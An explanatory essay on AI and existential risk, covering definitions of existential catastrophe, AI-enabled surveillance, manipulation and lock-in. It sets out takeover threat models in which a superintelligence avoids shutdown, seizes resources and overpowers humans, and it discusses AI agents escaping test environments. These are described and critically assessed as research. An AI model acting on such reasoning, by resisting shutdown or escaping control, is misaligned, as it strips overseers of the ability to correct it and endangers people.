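# AI, social change and the survival of humanity: how surveillance, manipulation and the loss of democratic control make the long-run future uncertain

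## What existential risk means, and where surveillance and manipulation come in

Existential risk is the risk of an event or process that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in its present form in 2002, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). The definition covers more than extinction, which is what most people think of when they hear the phrase. People in the field still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction if humanity survived, in large numbers and perhaps in some comfort, under rulers who watch everyone, shape what everyone believes and never have to give up power.

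### How Bostrom and Ord define it

The original definition of existential risk includes outcomes that people survive. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, from one person to the whole world, and by intensity, as either "endurable" or "terminal". An existential risk is both global and terminal, with an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples of terminal outcomes include non-fatal ones, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people.

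A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade counts as endurable under this classification, because humanity could eventually recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demotes some of the worst violence in history. Bostrom had partly anticipated this complaint, writing that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable. But the objection shows how much the definition depends on duration, since the same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted for ever.

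Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made duration explicit. An existential risk now had to be "crushing" in severity and "pan-generational" in scope, affecting all or almost all future generations. He also replaced the four classes of his first paper (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He defined these in terms of "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. "Humanity" in the paper means intelligent life originating on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to the human species would still count.

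The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses a simpler scheme in *The Precipice*, with three classes of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast (2020), he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to humanity, valued by the best that people could realistically reach. Extinction leaves a single future, in which humans make no more choices. A collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers leaves a few meagre options. A dystopia's political or economic system can also leave humanity stuck in a bad part of the range that was once possible.

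The two schemes overlap as follows, with an imagined future for each class.

| Bostrom's class (2013) | What defines it | An imagined future | Ord's class for that future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A badly programmed AI, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone | Extinction |
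| Permanent stagnation, by collapse | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | After a nuclear war the survivors live by subsistence farming and never rebuild industry | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Permanent stagnation, by plateau | As above | A world government bans new technology and watches everyone closely enough to stop any revolt | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but gains only a small part of the possible value and cannot put this right | The owners of the most powerful AI run a rich and technically advanced world to suit themselves, for ever | Unrecoverable dystopia |
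| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | A flourishing civilisation on many planets meets a stronger and hostile one | Extinction or dystopia, depending on what the conqueror does |

Bostrom's scheme therefore has no single category for a permanent surveillance state. It is a case of stagnation if the regime freezes technology, and a flawed realisation if the regime develops every technology but uses the proceeds to benefit only a few people. The 2002 paper has the same split, between a world government that halts progress (a "crunch") and a repressive global regime that commands advanced AI (a "shriek"). Bostrom thought at the time that crunches were much less probable than sudden extinction, but that shrieks had a substantial probability. Ord puts both regimes in one class, which seems more natural here because the people living under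 them would object for much the same reasons.

Ord divides dystopias further by who wants them. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises this typology and gives examples. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The entry's example, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people are content with a world that is nonetheless almost worthless. Bostrom has imagined such a society, which hands its work to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious,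 so the world stays busy and inventive but nobody is left to benefit.

Surveillance fits best with enforced dystopias, where it protects the rule of some people against the wishes of others. Manipulation blurs the line between enforced and desired dystopias. If rulers could reshape what people want, they could turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one without changing how people lived, and the inhabitants would say they were satisfied if surveyed.

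### Whether permanent control is as bad as extinction

Bostrom holds that the classes of existential risk that do not involve extinction are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and he names totalitarianism among the subjects that researchers are likely to neglect in favour of smaller and more familiar risks. His reasoning draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that only the second war would prevent the rest of human history.

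If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, the future holds 10^18 years of human life, or roughly 10^16 lives of normal length. Almost everything that extinction would destroy lies in those future lives. Anything that spoiled them to the same degree would destroy about as much, even if humanity survived.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) defines the term by comparison with premature extinction, counting any event that is nearly as bad, or worse. She finds a definition that covers only premature extinction too narrow because it omits outcomes that analysts fear at least as much, such as an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world and leaves most future people in very poor conditions. She has some sympathy with readers who find "existential" an odd word for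 events that everyone survives, but she keeps it for continuity. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of that narrower subject, instead uses "extinction risk" and "existential risk" as separate terms.

People can disagree about how much of the future's value a permanent dystopia would preserve. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what an immediate and painless extinction would destroy. If we call this value V, a permanent dystopia that preserves a fraction d of it destroys (1 − d)V. If d is 0.05, the dystopia is 95 per cent as bad as extinction. If life under the regime is worse than no life at all, d is negative and the dystopia is worse than extinction. But if most people under the regime lead decent though unfree lives, d might be 0.5 or more, and the claim that the two catastrophes are of one kind looks much weaker. These numbers are invented, and no measurement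 could settle them, because d depends on how much freedom matters compared with health, comfort and company.

Bostrom accepts that identifying a flawed realisation requires deciding what is valuable, whereas extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions. The EA Forum entry points out that, on classical utilitarianism, a world in which everyone for ever lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, because a far happier world had been possible. Most people use the word very differently. Other moral views see little or no loss in extinction, for example because they give relieving suffering a strong priority over creating happiness. Greaves observes that people who hold such views are still likely to regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. The case for fearing permanent control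 therefore does not rest entirely on the case for fearing extinction.

A dictatorship, unlike extinction, is not necessarily permanent. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted takeover of the world that seems very likely to last. If an existential catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, observers soon after the takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, because the dictatorship might prove short. This is one reason to consider definitions based on expected value, which weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Under such a definition, a takeover with, say, a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever could count as an existential catastrophe from the first day, even if the regime later fell.

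Bostrom's own argument gives some reason to doubt that any regime would last. He argues that the longer humanity stays at a middling level of technology, the more likely it is to either reach technological maturity or collapse. A government that wanted to keep the world unchanged for millions of years would have to suppress every revolt and survive every succession dispute, and earlier governments have not managed this. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" might solve this problem by strengthening a regime until it could not be overthrown. The 2002 paper has a similar remark about surveillance and mind control, illustrated by Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Both remarks are brief conjectures, and Bostrom does not try to show in either paper that such methods would work.

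### What AI adds

AI has since suggested less exotic methods than mind-altering chemicals, and they bear on three separate things.

Surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about what people do, say and think. For a long time, states could record far more than they could pay people to listen to or read, which protected most people most of the time. AI makes it cheap to analyse everything a state collects. Software can transcribe every call, search every message and send officials the few that matter.

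Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is a broader term that also includes honest argument. Propagandists used to write one message for millions of people, and it did not quite fit most of them. An AI system can write a different message for each person and answer their objections in conversation, across a whole population at once.

Democratic control is lost when citizens can no longer remove or constrain those who make the main decisions, whether or not elections continue. Rulers have always needed other people to staff their offices, fill their armies and pay their taxes, and those people could refuse. The more of this work AI does, the less human cooperation rulers need and the less effect a refusal has.

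These changes do not all require the same technology. Software that sorts messages or writes propaganda can be fairly limited. Replacing most human workers and soldiers would take something closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, along with machines to do the physical work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes how a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals might form a world government based on the group's own peculiar values.

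The three can also work together. For example, a government that learns of a planned strike at a port might use software to read the dockworkers' messages and identify the organisers within hours of their first conversation. By evening, the AI assistant on each person's phone could be giving them a tailored reason to oppose the strike, such as a fear of empty shops or a rumour of foreign money. Some dockworkers might still walk out, but automated cranes and vehicles would keep moving cargo without them.

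With only one of these powers, the government would be much less secure. If it could watch everybody but still relied on human police, the police might side with the strikers. If it controlled the news but needed the dockworkers, it might have to bargain with them. If it needed nobody's labour but could not tell who was organising, it might face an unexpected revolt. Because each power makes up for a weakness the others leave, they could matter more together than separately. The example depends on all the systems working as their owners intend and staying under the same people's control for generations.

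There are four competing views of these dangers. People who put survival first regard extinction as the only irreversible loss, and treat surveillance and manipulation mainly as risk factors, conditions that make extinction more likely. Others think AI could let a few people establish a lock-in, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to change for a very long time, and that their rule would be as final as extinction. Some researchers doubt that a single event is necessary, and expect many smaller harms to weaken society until it cannot recover. Critics of the existential framing argue that concern with humanity's distant potential draws attention away from people whom governments and companies are already harming.

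## The view that survival comes first

People who put survival first argue that the survivors of a disaster can still respond to it and learn from it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Even under the worst dictatorship, people can resist, wait for the dictator to die, or raise children who may have better luck. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution had watched an earlier democracy fail, and they tried to close the gaps that Hitler had used.

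The difference matters more the longer the future might be. Suppose a world dictatorship had a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given century. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000 years, a tiny part of the time the Earth may stay habitable. By contrast, humanity could never recover from extinction. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the argument fails if AI can remove any chance of a regime falling, or if another dictatorship replaces each one that falls. But on this reasoning, someone can fear a world dictatorship a great deal and still think extinction is worse.

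In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about his book, Ord reasons that a species which has lasted about 2,000 centuries probably faces a natural extinction risk below one in 2,000 per century. That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which are no more dangerous than they used to be, but it is no guide to the risk from a technology that people invented within the last century.

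Bostrom turned the priority into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, connects the rule with Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued there that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk.

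Maxipok alone does not rank extinction above permanent dystopia, because Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes. Putting survival first also requires believing that extinction or an AI takeover is much more likely than a dictatorship that never ends. The argument for that belief depends mostly on AI.

### The takeover argument

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the argument with very little hedging in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They reach this conclusion in three steps.

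The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal, because being good at finding means does not determine which ends to pursue. This is only a claim about what is possible, and it could be true even if every actual superintelligence were kind. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, therefore adds a claim about practice, on which the argument mostly depends: current methods of building AI can produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape.

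The next step in the argument is that almost any large, open-ended goal leads to the same sub-goals. A system will achieve more of such a goal with more computers and energy, and will achieve none of it after somebody switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody had given it anything like a survival instinct. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might compete for the same resources. Humans would be in the way, as an anthill is in the way of a road, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the problem is "not malice, but indifference".

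By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would prefer to act quickly, because a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong. The supplement mentions people who worry that AI might persuade humanity to stop having children and die out over a century. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would have no reason to choose such a slow method if a faster one were available.

Finally, the argument depends on AI being more capable than humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against a modern chess program, which a person has no hope of winning. If they are right, an AI takeover would be much harder to reverse than a dictatorship. The AI would not grow old, it might not depend on human officials, and it would have good reason to make sure that people could never threaten it again.

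Each step leaves room for doubt. According to a review in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Even according to the supplement, a superintelligence could care deeply about people. The argument thus depends on how difficult it is to build one that does, which cannot be inferred from the orthogonality thesis.

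The step about sub-goals applies most clearly to systems with goals they can never finish. A system that does one limited task and then stops gains little from taking over a power station. But companies have commercial reasons to build systems that work on long projects with little supervision, so it would be unwise to assume that every system will be limited in this way.

The chess comparison is the weakest part of the argument. In chess, both players start with equal forces and see the whole board. A newly built superintelligence would own no factories and would run on electricity that people supply, while people would start with nearly all the resources. Even the best chess program loses if its handicap is large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people are unlikely to keep their advantage, since companies and governments are eager to connect AI to everything they run. That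 seems a better argument than the chess comparison, but it depends on human decisions, and people might decide not to connect AI so widely.

Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares think such systems would be more likely to divide the available resources among themselves and shut out newcomers. Even if they are wrong, a balance between machines might not protect anyone else, just as agreements between great powers have often gone badly for small countries.

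### From severe disruption to extinction

If an AI escaped human control, several more things would have to happen before everyone was dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which a dangerous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world and those effects spread widely. Attempts to intervene fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. The outcome becomes existential only after efforts to preserve or restore what people need also fail. The paper stresses that the order can vary and that some steps may happen together. But each step needs its own evidence.

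Financial collapse, a regional war or the failure of the world's communications could kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone. People live in many different places and conditions, and some would adapt. Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, found substantial areas where people could still live even in climate models with up to about 20 degrees of warming.

However, unlike warming, a hostile superintelligence might search for survivors. This affects how we should assess the sequence, which has six transitions. If each had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 1.6 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance for each, the probability would be about 53 per cent. The 50 and 90 per cent figures are also invented, since Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability.

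Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI system that studies the barriers against it and plans around them, so a system able to get past one would probably get past the next. People who imagine an accident instead expect each barrier to have a fair chance of holding. Much of the disagreement about extinction comes from this difference.

People also disagree about how much it matters that nobody can describe the last steps in detail. Ord points out that nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, until the early 1980s. People who feared before then that nuclear war might end humanity were not foolish just because they did not yet know the mechanism. Ord uses the example to discuss climate change, and it applies to AI as well, but it supports only a modest conclusion. His estimate of the existential risk from climate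 change, which rests mainly on the possibility of unknown mechanisms, is about one in a thousand over a century.

Break-ins by AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are a good test of this reasoning. When an agent gets out of a test environment and into another organisation's computers, containment has failed. Its developers have misjudged what it could reach or what it would do, and it may have caused real damage while finishing a task. This failure is evidence for the early part of the sequence. If engineers then find the agent and cut off its access, a later barrier has held. The break-in does not show that the agent could run power stations without human staff, survive a determined effort to remove it, or harm people who barely depend on computers.

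Break-ins that do limited damage still matter, because a barrier that fails against one generation of agents is unlikely to hold against a more capable one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to understand, restrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than the capacity for control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, but repeated break-ins would be a reason to doubt that it does.

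### Surveillance and manipulation as risk factors

Someone who cares only about survival still has reason to worry about social harms, because they may act as what Ord calls risk factors. Conditions that make a catastrophe less likely are security factors, in the terms of the EA Forum's *existential risk factor* entry. To measure a risk factor, Ord compares the total existential risk as things stand with what it would be if the factor were at its lowest possible level:

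contribution of the factor = total risk now − total risk with the factor at its lowest level

Suppose the total risk over the next century is 10 per cent, and that it would be 7 per cent if no country feared being overtaken by a rival. Rivalry between countries then indirectly contributes 3 percentage points. It might lead governments to build more weapons, or to release an AI system before anyone had tested it properly.

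Contributions of this kind can overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. Suppose that removing disinformation alone would reduce the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, removing rivalry alone would reduce it to 7 per cent, and removing both would reduce it to 6 per cent. The separate reductions add up to 5 points, but removing both reduces the risk by only 4. The extra point comes from counting twice the catastrophes that need both conditions, since removing either would prevent them. Ord accepts this overlap, which is not a problem as long as nobody treats the contributions as separate shares of the total risk.

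His own example is war between great powers. He guesses that eliminating the possibility of such a war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be a little under 2 percentage points, far more than the direct risk from asteroids. A diplomat who has never heard of existential risk may therefore do more for human survival by making war less likely than an astronomer does by tracking asteroids.

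Ord is more sceptical of stories in which two unlikely disasters coincide. If two independent events each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, the chance of both happening together is one in ten thousand. A risk factor matters much more if it is already common and makes one of the largest risks somewhat worse. For example, if poor public information had raised the risk from AI by a tenth, to 5 per cent, removing that influence would reduce the risk by almost half a percentage point.

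Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI that existed when they wrote. Their paper appeared a few months before ChatGPT, so they mostly discuss recommendation algorithms, facial recognition and tools for cyberattack and defence. They trace several causal paths from these systems to existential risk, none of which requires AGI.

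Relations between states have the most connections in their diagram. If governments believe they are in an AI race, they may neglect safety and put less effort into addressing other dangers. If the race becomes a military confrontation, the use of nuclear or biological weapons becomes more likely. Cyberattacks add to the same tensions. The path to unaligned AGI is especially relevant to the takeover argument, because a hurried developer has less time to find out what goals a system has learned.

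Damage to public information leads to disaster more indirectly. Social media companies use algorithms to hold people's attention, and content that makes people angry tends to do this well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the resulting polarisation makes compromise harder for elected politicians, and that misinformation makes it harder for the public to respond to a pandemic or to climate change. Convincing fakes could make matters worse by spreading false stories and by giving guilty people an excuse to dismiss true ones. During COVID-19, false claims about vaccines spread widely online. With a much deadlier disease, similar claims could lead to far more deaths, though showing that this could cause extinction would need separate evidence.

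Governments can also weaken when companies become too powerful to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed making technology platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the episode shows bargaining power more than a loss of control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that corporate lobbying and political division over regulation could leave governments less able to deal with larger dangers.

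Surveillance has only one path in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, and it leads to a stable repressive regime. Such a regime is itself an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so surveillance is a risk factor for dystopia rather than extinction. They tentatively conclude that surveillance is less concerning than tension between states, which affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. They rightly call any such comparison "speculative at best", because one strong path can matter more than five weak ones and they give no figures for any of the paths.

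The diagram probably also omits some paths. A doctor who knows that the authorities read her messages may hesitate to report a new disease that they would prefer to keep quiet. An engineer at a state laboratory may keep his doubts about an AI system to himself. In both cases surveillance would make extinction more likely by removing a warning, even if no regime became permanent. Surveillance might also help the authorities catch someone making a biological weapon, so it could raise or lower the risk of extinction overall.

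Ord himself calls the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything worthwhile might reduce existential risk a little, so people could keep doing whatever they already cared about and describe it as protecting humanity. *A critique of the precipice*, written by four participants in a critical-review exercise, raises a related problem. It describes one person who prioritises AI because it is the most probable risk and may come without warning, and another who prioritises nuclear war because it could come sooner and would also act as a risk factor. It argues that Ord offers no clear way to settle the dispute. His measure puts direct risks and risk factors in the same units, but the numbers still come largely from judgement, so two people with different intuitions can use the same formula to defend opposite priorities.

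A deeper objection is that the measure counts only existential catastrophes and leaves out lesser permanent harms. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that Bostrom's Maxipok rule assumes that possible futures fall into two clusters with little in between. In an example from the Forethought version of their essay, governments can form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Under Maxipok, they should form it, because a 5 per cent loss is not an existential catastrophe.

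The authoritarian world government has the lower expected value. It would preserve 95 per cent of the future's value for certain, whereas the status quo has a 99 per cent chance of preserving all of it. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the status quo would preserve only 90 per cent on average, and the world government would be the better choice. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone could therefore accept a great deal of authoritarian control to prevent it, provided that the control would work and that no freer arrangement would.

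## The view that lasting rule by a few would be as final as extinction

Calculations suggesting that any dictatorship will eventually fall assume that its chance of falling stays the same every century. People who fear permanent rule by a few think AI could make a regime harder to overthrow the longer it lasted. Suppose a world dictatorship had a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first century, and that this chance halved with each century it survived. It would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. These figures are made up, but they show that a regime could start out fairly fragile and still probably last for ever.

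Anyone who ranks this danger with extinction claims that such rule is technically possible, that it is likely enough to worry about, and that it would be about as bad as everyone dying. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence. A historian might agree that AI could keep a world dictatorship in power for a million years and still doubt that anyone will ever establish one.

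### Why totalitarian regimes have ended so far

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the question in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He describes totalitarian governments as trying to remake human behaviour, which takes far more brutality than staying in power. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky. He admits that there are very few cases to go on, and he counts the communist governments of eastern Europe as one observation because their falls were so closely connected.

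He thinks luck played a large part in it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. His generals had favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have followed one and ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Economic failure did not bring their systems down either. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

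The leaders who followed Stalin and Mao changed both countries. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who won the struggle to succeed Mao, in effect returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew beyond his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. On this account, the greatest threat to a totalitarian regime is a sceptic who rises through the ruling party.

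Caplan attributes much of that scepticism to senior officials seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then misses new ideas and slowly falls behind countries that may one day be strong enough to remove it. A world government would avoid this dilemma because its officials would have no better-off country to compare with their own, and science could stagnate without letting a rival get ahead. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the world was in the twentieth century.

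Caplan worried less about surveillance than about technologies that might solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters, genetic selection for obedience, or drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Better surveillance would catch more dissidents, but in his view they were never the main threat, and the later Soviet Union kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand of them a year.

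He also gave probabilities that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None, given everything he knew at the time | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide freely how to use it | 3% |
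| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures imply that Caplan put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20 per cent, because a quarter of anything higher would exceed his overall 5 per cent. A regime that fell after 1,000 years could still leave humanity almost all of its future, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of existential catastrophe.

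Caplan's reasoning hardly involves AI. In a footnote, he discusses a 2006 paper in which Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a field such as nanotechology or AI might lead to world government without democratic consent. In Caplan's account of the idea, the country that made the breakthrough could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. He thought modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. Much of the later disagreement is about whether he was right on this point.

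### How AGI could keep a regime in power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They consider an important feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if even a very well-informed observer would have been uncertain about it before then, but would give far fewer outcomes a serious chance afterwards.

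Finnveden and his co-authors avoid Ord's simpler definition, that key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change, because whether change is possible depends on who might make it. Suppose a ruler gives AI systems the power to amend the constitution but designs them never to want to. We could easily predict that the constitution won't change, but it would be hard to say whether it can. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their own definition does not distinguish a tyrant's rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

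Extinction is a lock-in under this definition, which gives some support to grouping the two dangers together. But a lock-in can also be good. People might want to permanently protect basic rights, or the rule that voters decide everything else. Some stability of that kind may even be necessary to prevent a tyrant from locking in something worse.

The argument that lasting rule is feasible starts from four things that have ended past governments, one of which is foreign intervention. Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after it had lasted about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a government just by being richer or better armed. Japan's rulers had almost completely suppressed firearms, but took them up again when an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fear, barring contact with aliens.

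Ageing and death also remove governments, because successors and new generations want different things. AI systems do not age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places, beyond an assassin's reach. It is unclear how much longer this would keep regimes in power. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This may be consistent with Caplan's emphasis on succession, because Sandberg's figure is an average over dictators in general, many of whom lose power in other ways. Caplan was writing about a few totalitarian regimes that had already crushed their opponents, where death might matter much more.

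New technology and new ways of organising society can undermine a regime by favouring different values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if people had invented every major technology. It might matter little well before then, because a regime far stronger than its rivals could adopt a new invention faster than they could exploit it.

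Finally, governments fall to rebellion, either because soldiers and officials join the rebels or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat loyal troops. A regime with AI soldiers and AI officials would have nobody who might defect. If it also had an overwhelming advantage in weapons and numbers, a popular rising would fail. Finnveden and his co-authors calculate that a rich society with AGI could assign an AI system to watch each person constantly for a small part of its economic output, though they doubt that a regime would need to do this.

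All of this assumes that AI systems reliably do what the regime wants, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Researchers call this problem alignment. A dictator would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it, because systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and the regime could ban more capable rivals and spend years testing its own systems. If even this proved too hard, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that AI systems with goals of their own would end up in charge, in which case people would not govern themselves either.

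### Whether the regime's goals would stay the same

A permanent regime would also have to preserve its aims. Written texts are a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store its aims in whole minds, perhaps digital emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant. Officials could then start up a fresh copy when they faced a new problem and ask it for a ruling.

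Computers can protect such a record against physical damage extremely well through error correction. In the simplest version, the regime keeps several copies of the record and, for each digit, uses the value that most copies share. If every copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies, about 0.001 per cent with five, and less than one in two billion with eleven. Each extra pair of copies adds a little to the cost and makes an error many times less likely.

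Engineers can protect calculations in the same way by running each step on several machines. For a calculation of w steps, the total work grows in proportion to w log w, rather than w without protection. A calculation of a trillion steps therefore needs only about twice as much duplication per step as a calculation of a million. Both results hold only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would have to spread its copies around the world.

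But an AI system that runs a country has to take in new facts, and some of them may change its goals in ways that error correction does not prevent. People's values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can rearrange. If AGI turns out to be similar, a regime could store its founding aims perfectly and still drift away from them in practice. Goals also depend on concepts that may not last. A regime founded to protect "the nation" would have to decide what that meant after thousands of years in which borders, languages and peoples had changed beyond recognition.

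Finnveden and his co-authors raise most of these doubts themselves, and say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson's contrasting picture of the far future, in which colonists who vary widely spread through space and selection favours some over others. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a "weak point" of that argument in the title of a 2021 essay.

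As a precaution, the regime could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, or have less-informed copies check the conduct of copies that had learned more. It could also put each important question to many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and follow the majority. This would work well against random drift, but it would not help if the same discovery led every copy to the same unwelcome conclusion, because the copies' judgments would not be independent.

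In that case the regime could try to keep its AI systems from ever meeting the troublesome idea. At the extreme, this would mean banning philosophy and perhaps stopping all technological progress. A frozen society might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, but that is at least a billion years away. If careful reflection leads all minds to similar moral conclusions, however, only regimes that refused to reflect could keep bad values. Finnveden and his co-authors hope that such refusals would be rare.

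They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it without leaving the planet. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. The claim about millions of years is much easier to believe, but it is also largely untested. No AI system has governed anything for a decade, let alone kept its goals unchanged through a revolution in science.

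*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what people could do, and says little about whether they would do it. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change. The paper also does not claim that stability would necessarily take great effort, since values might settle by default once people stopped dying and inventing new technologies. Its central case begins with most of the world's economic and military powers already agreeing to set up the institution, so someone who fears rule by a few must still explain how those few could reach such a position.

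### How a small group could take power

Seizing a country has usually required many people's cooperation. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The rest of the army did not intervene, but Kapp gave up within days because civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike brought the city to a halt.

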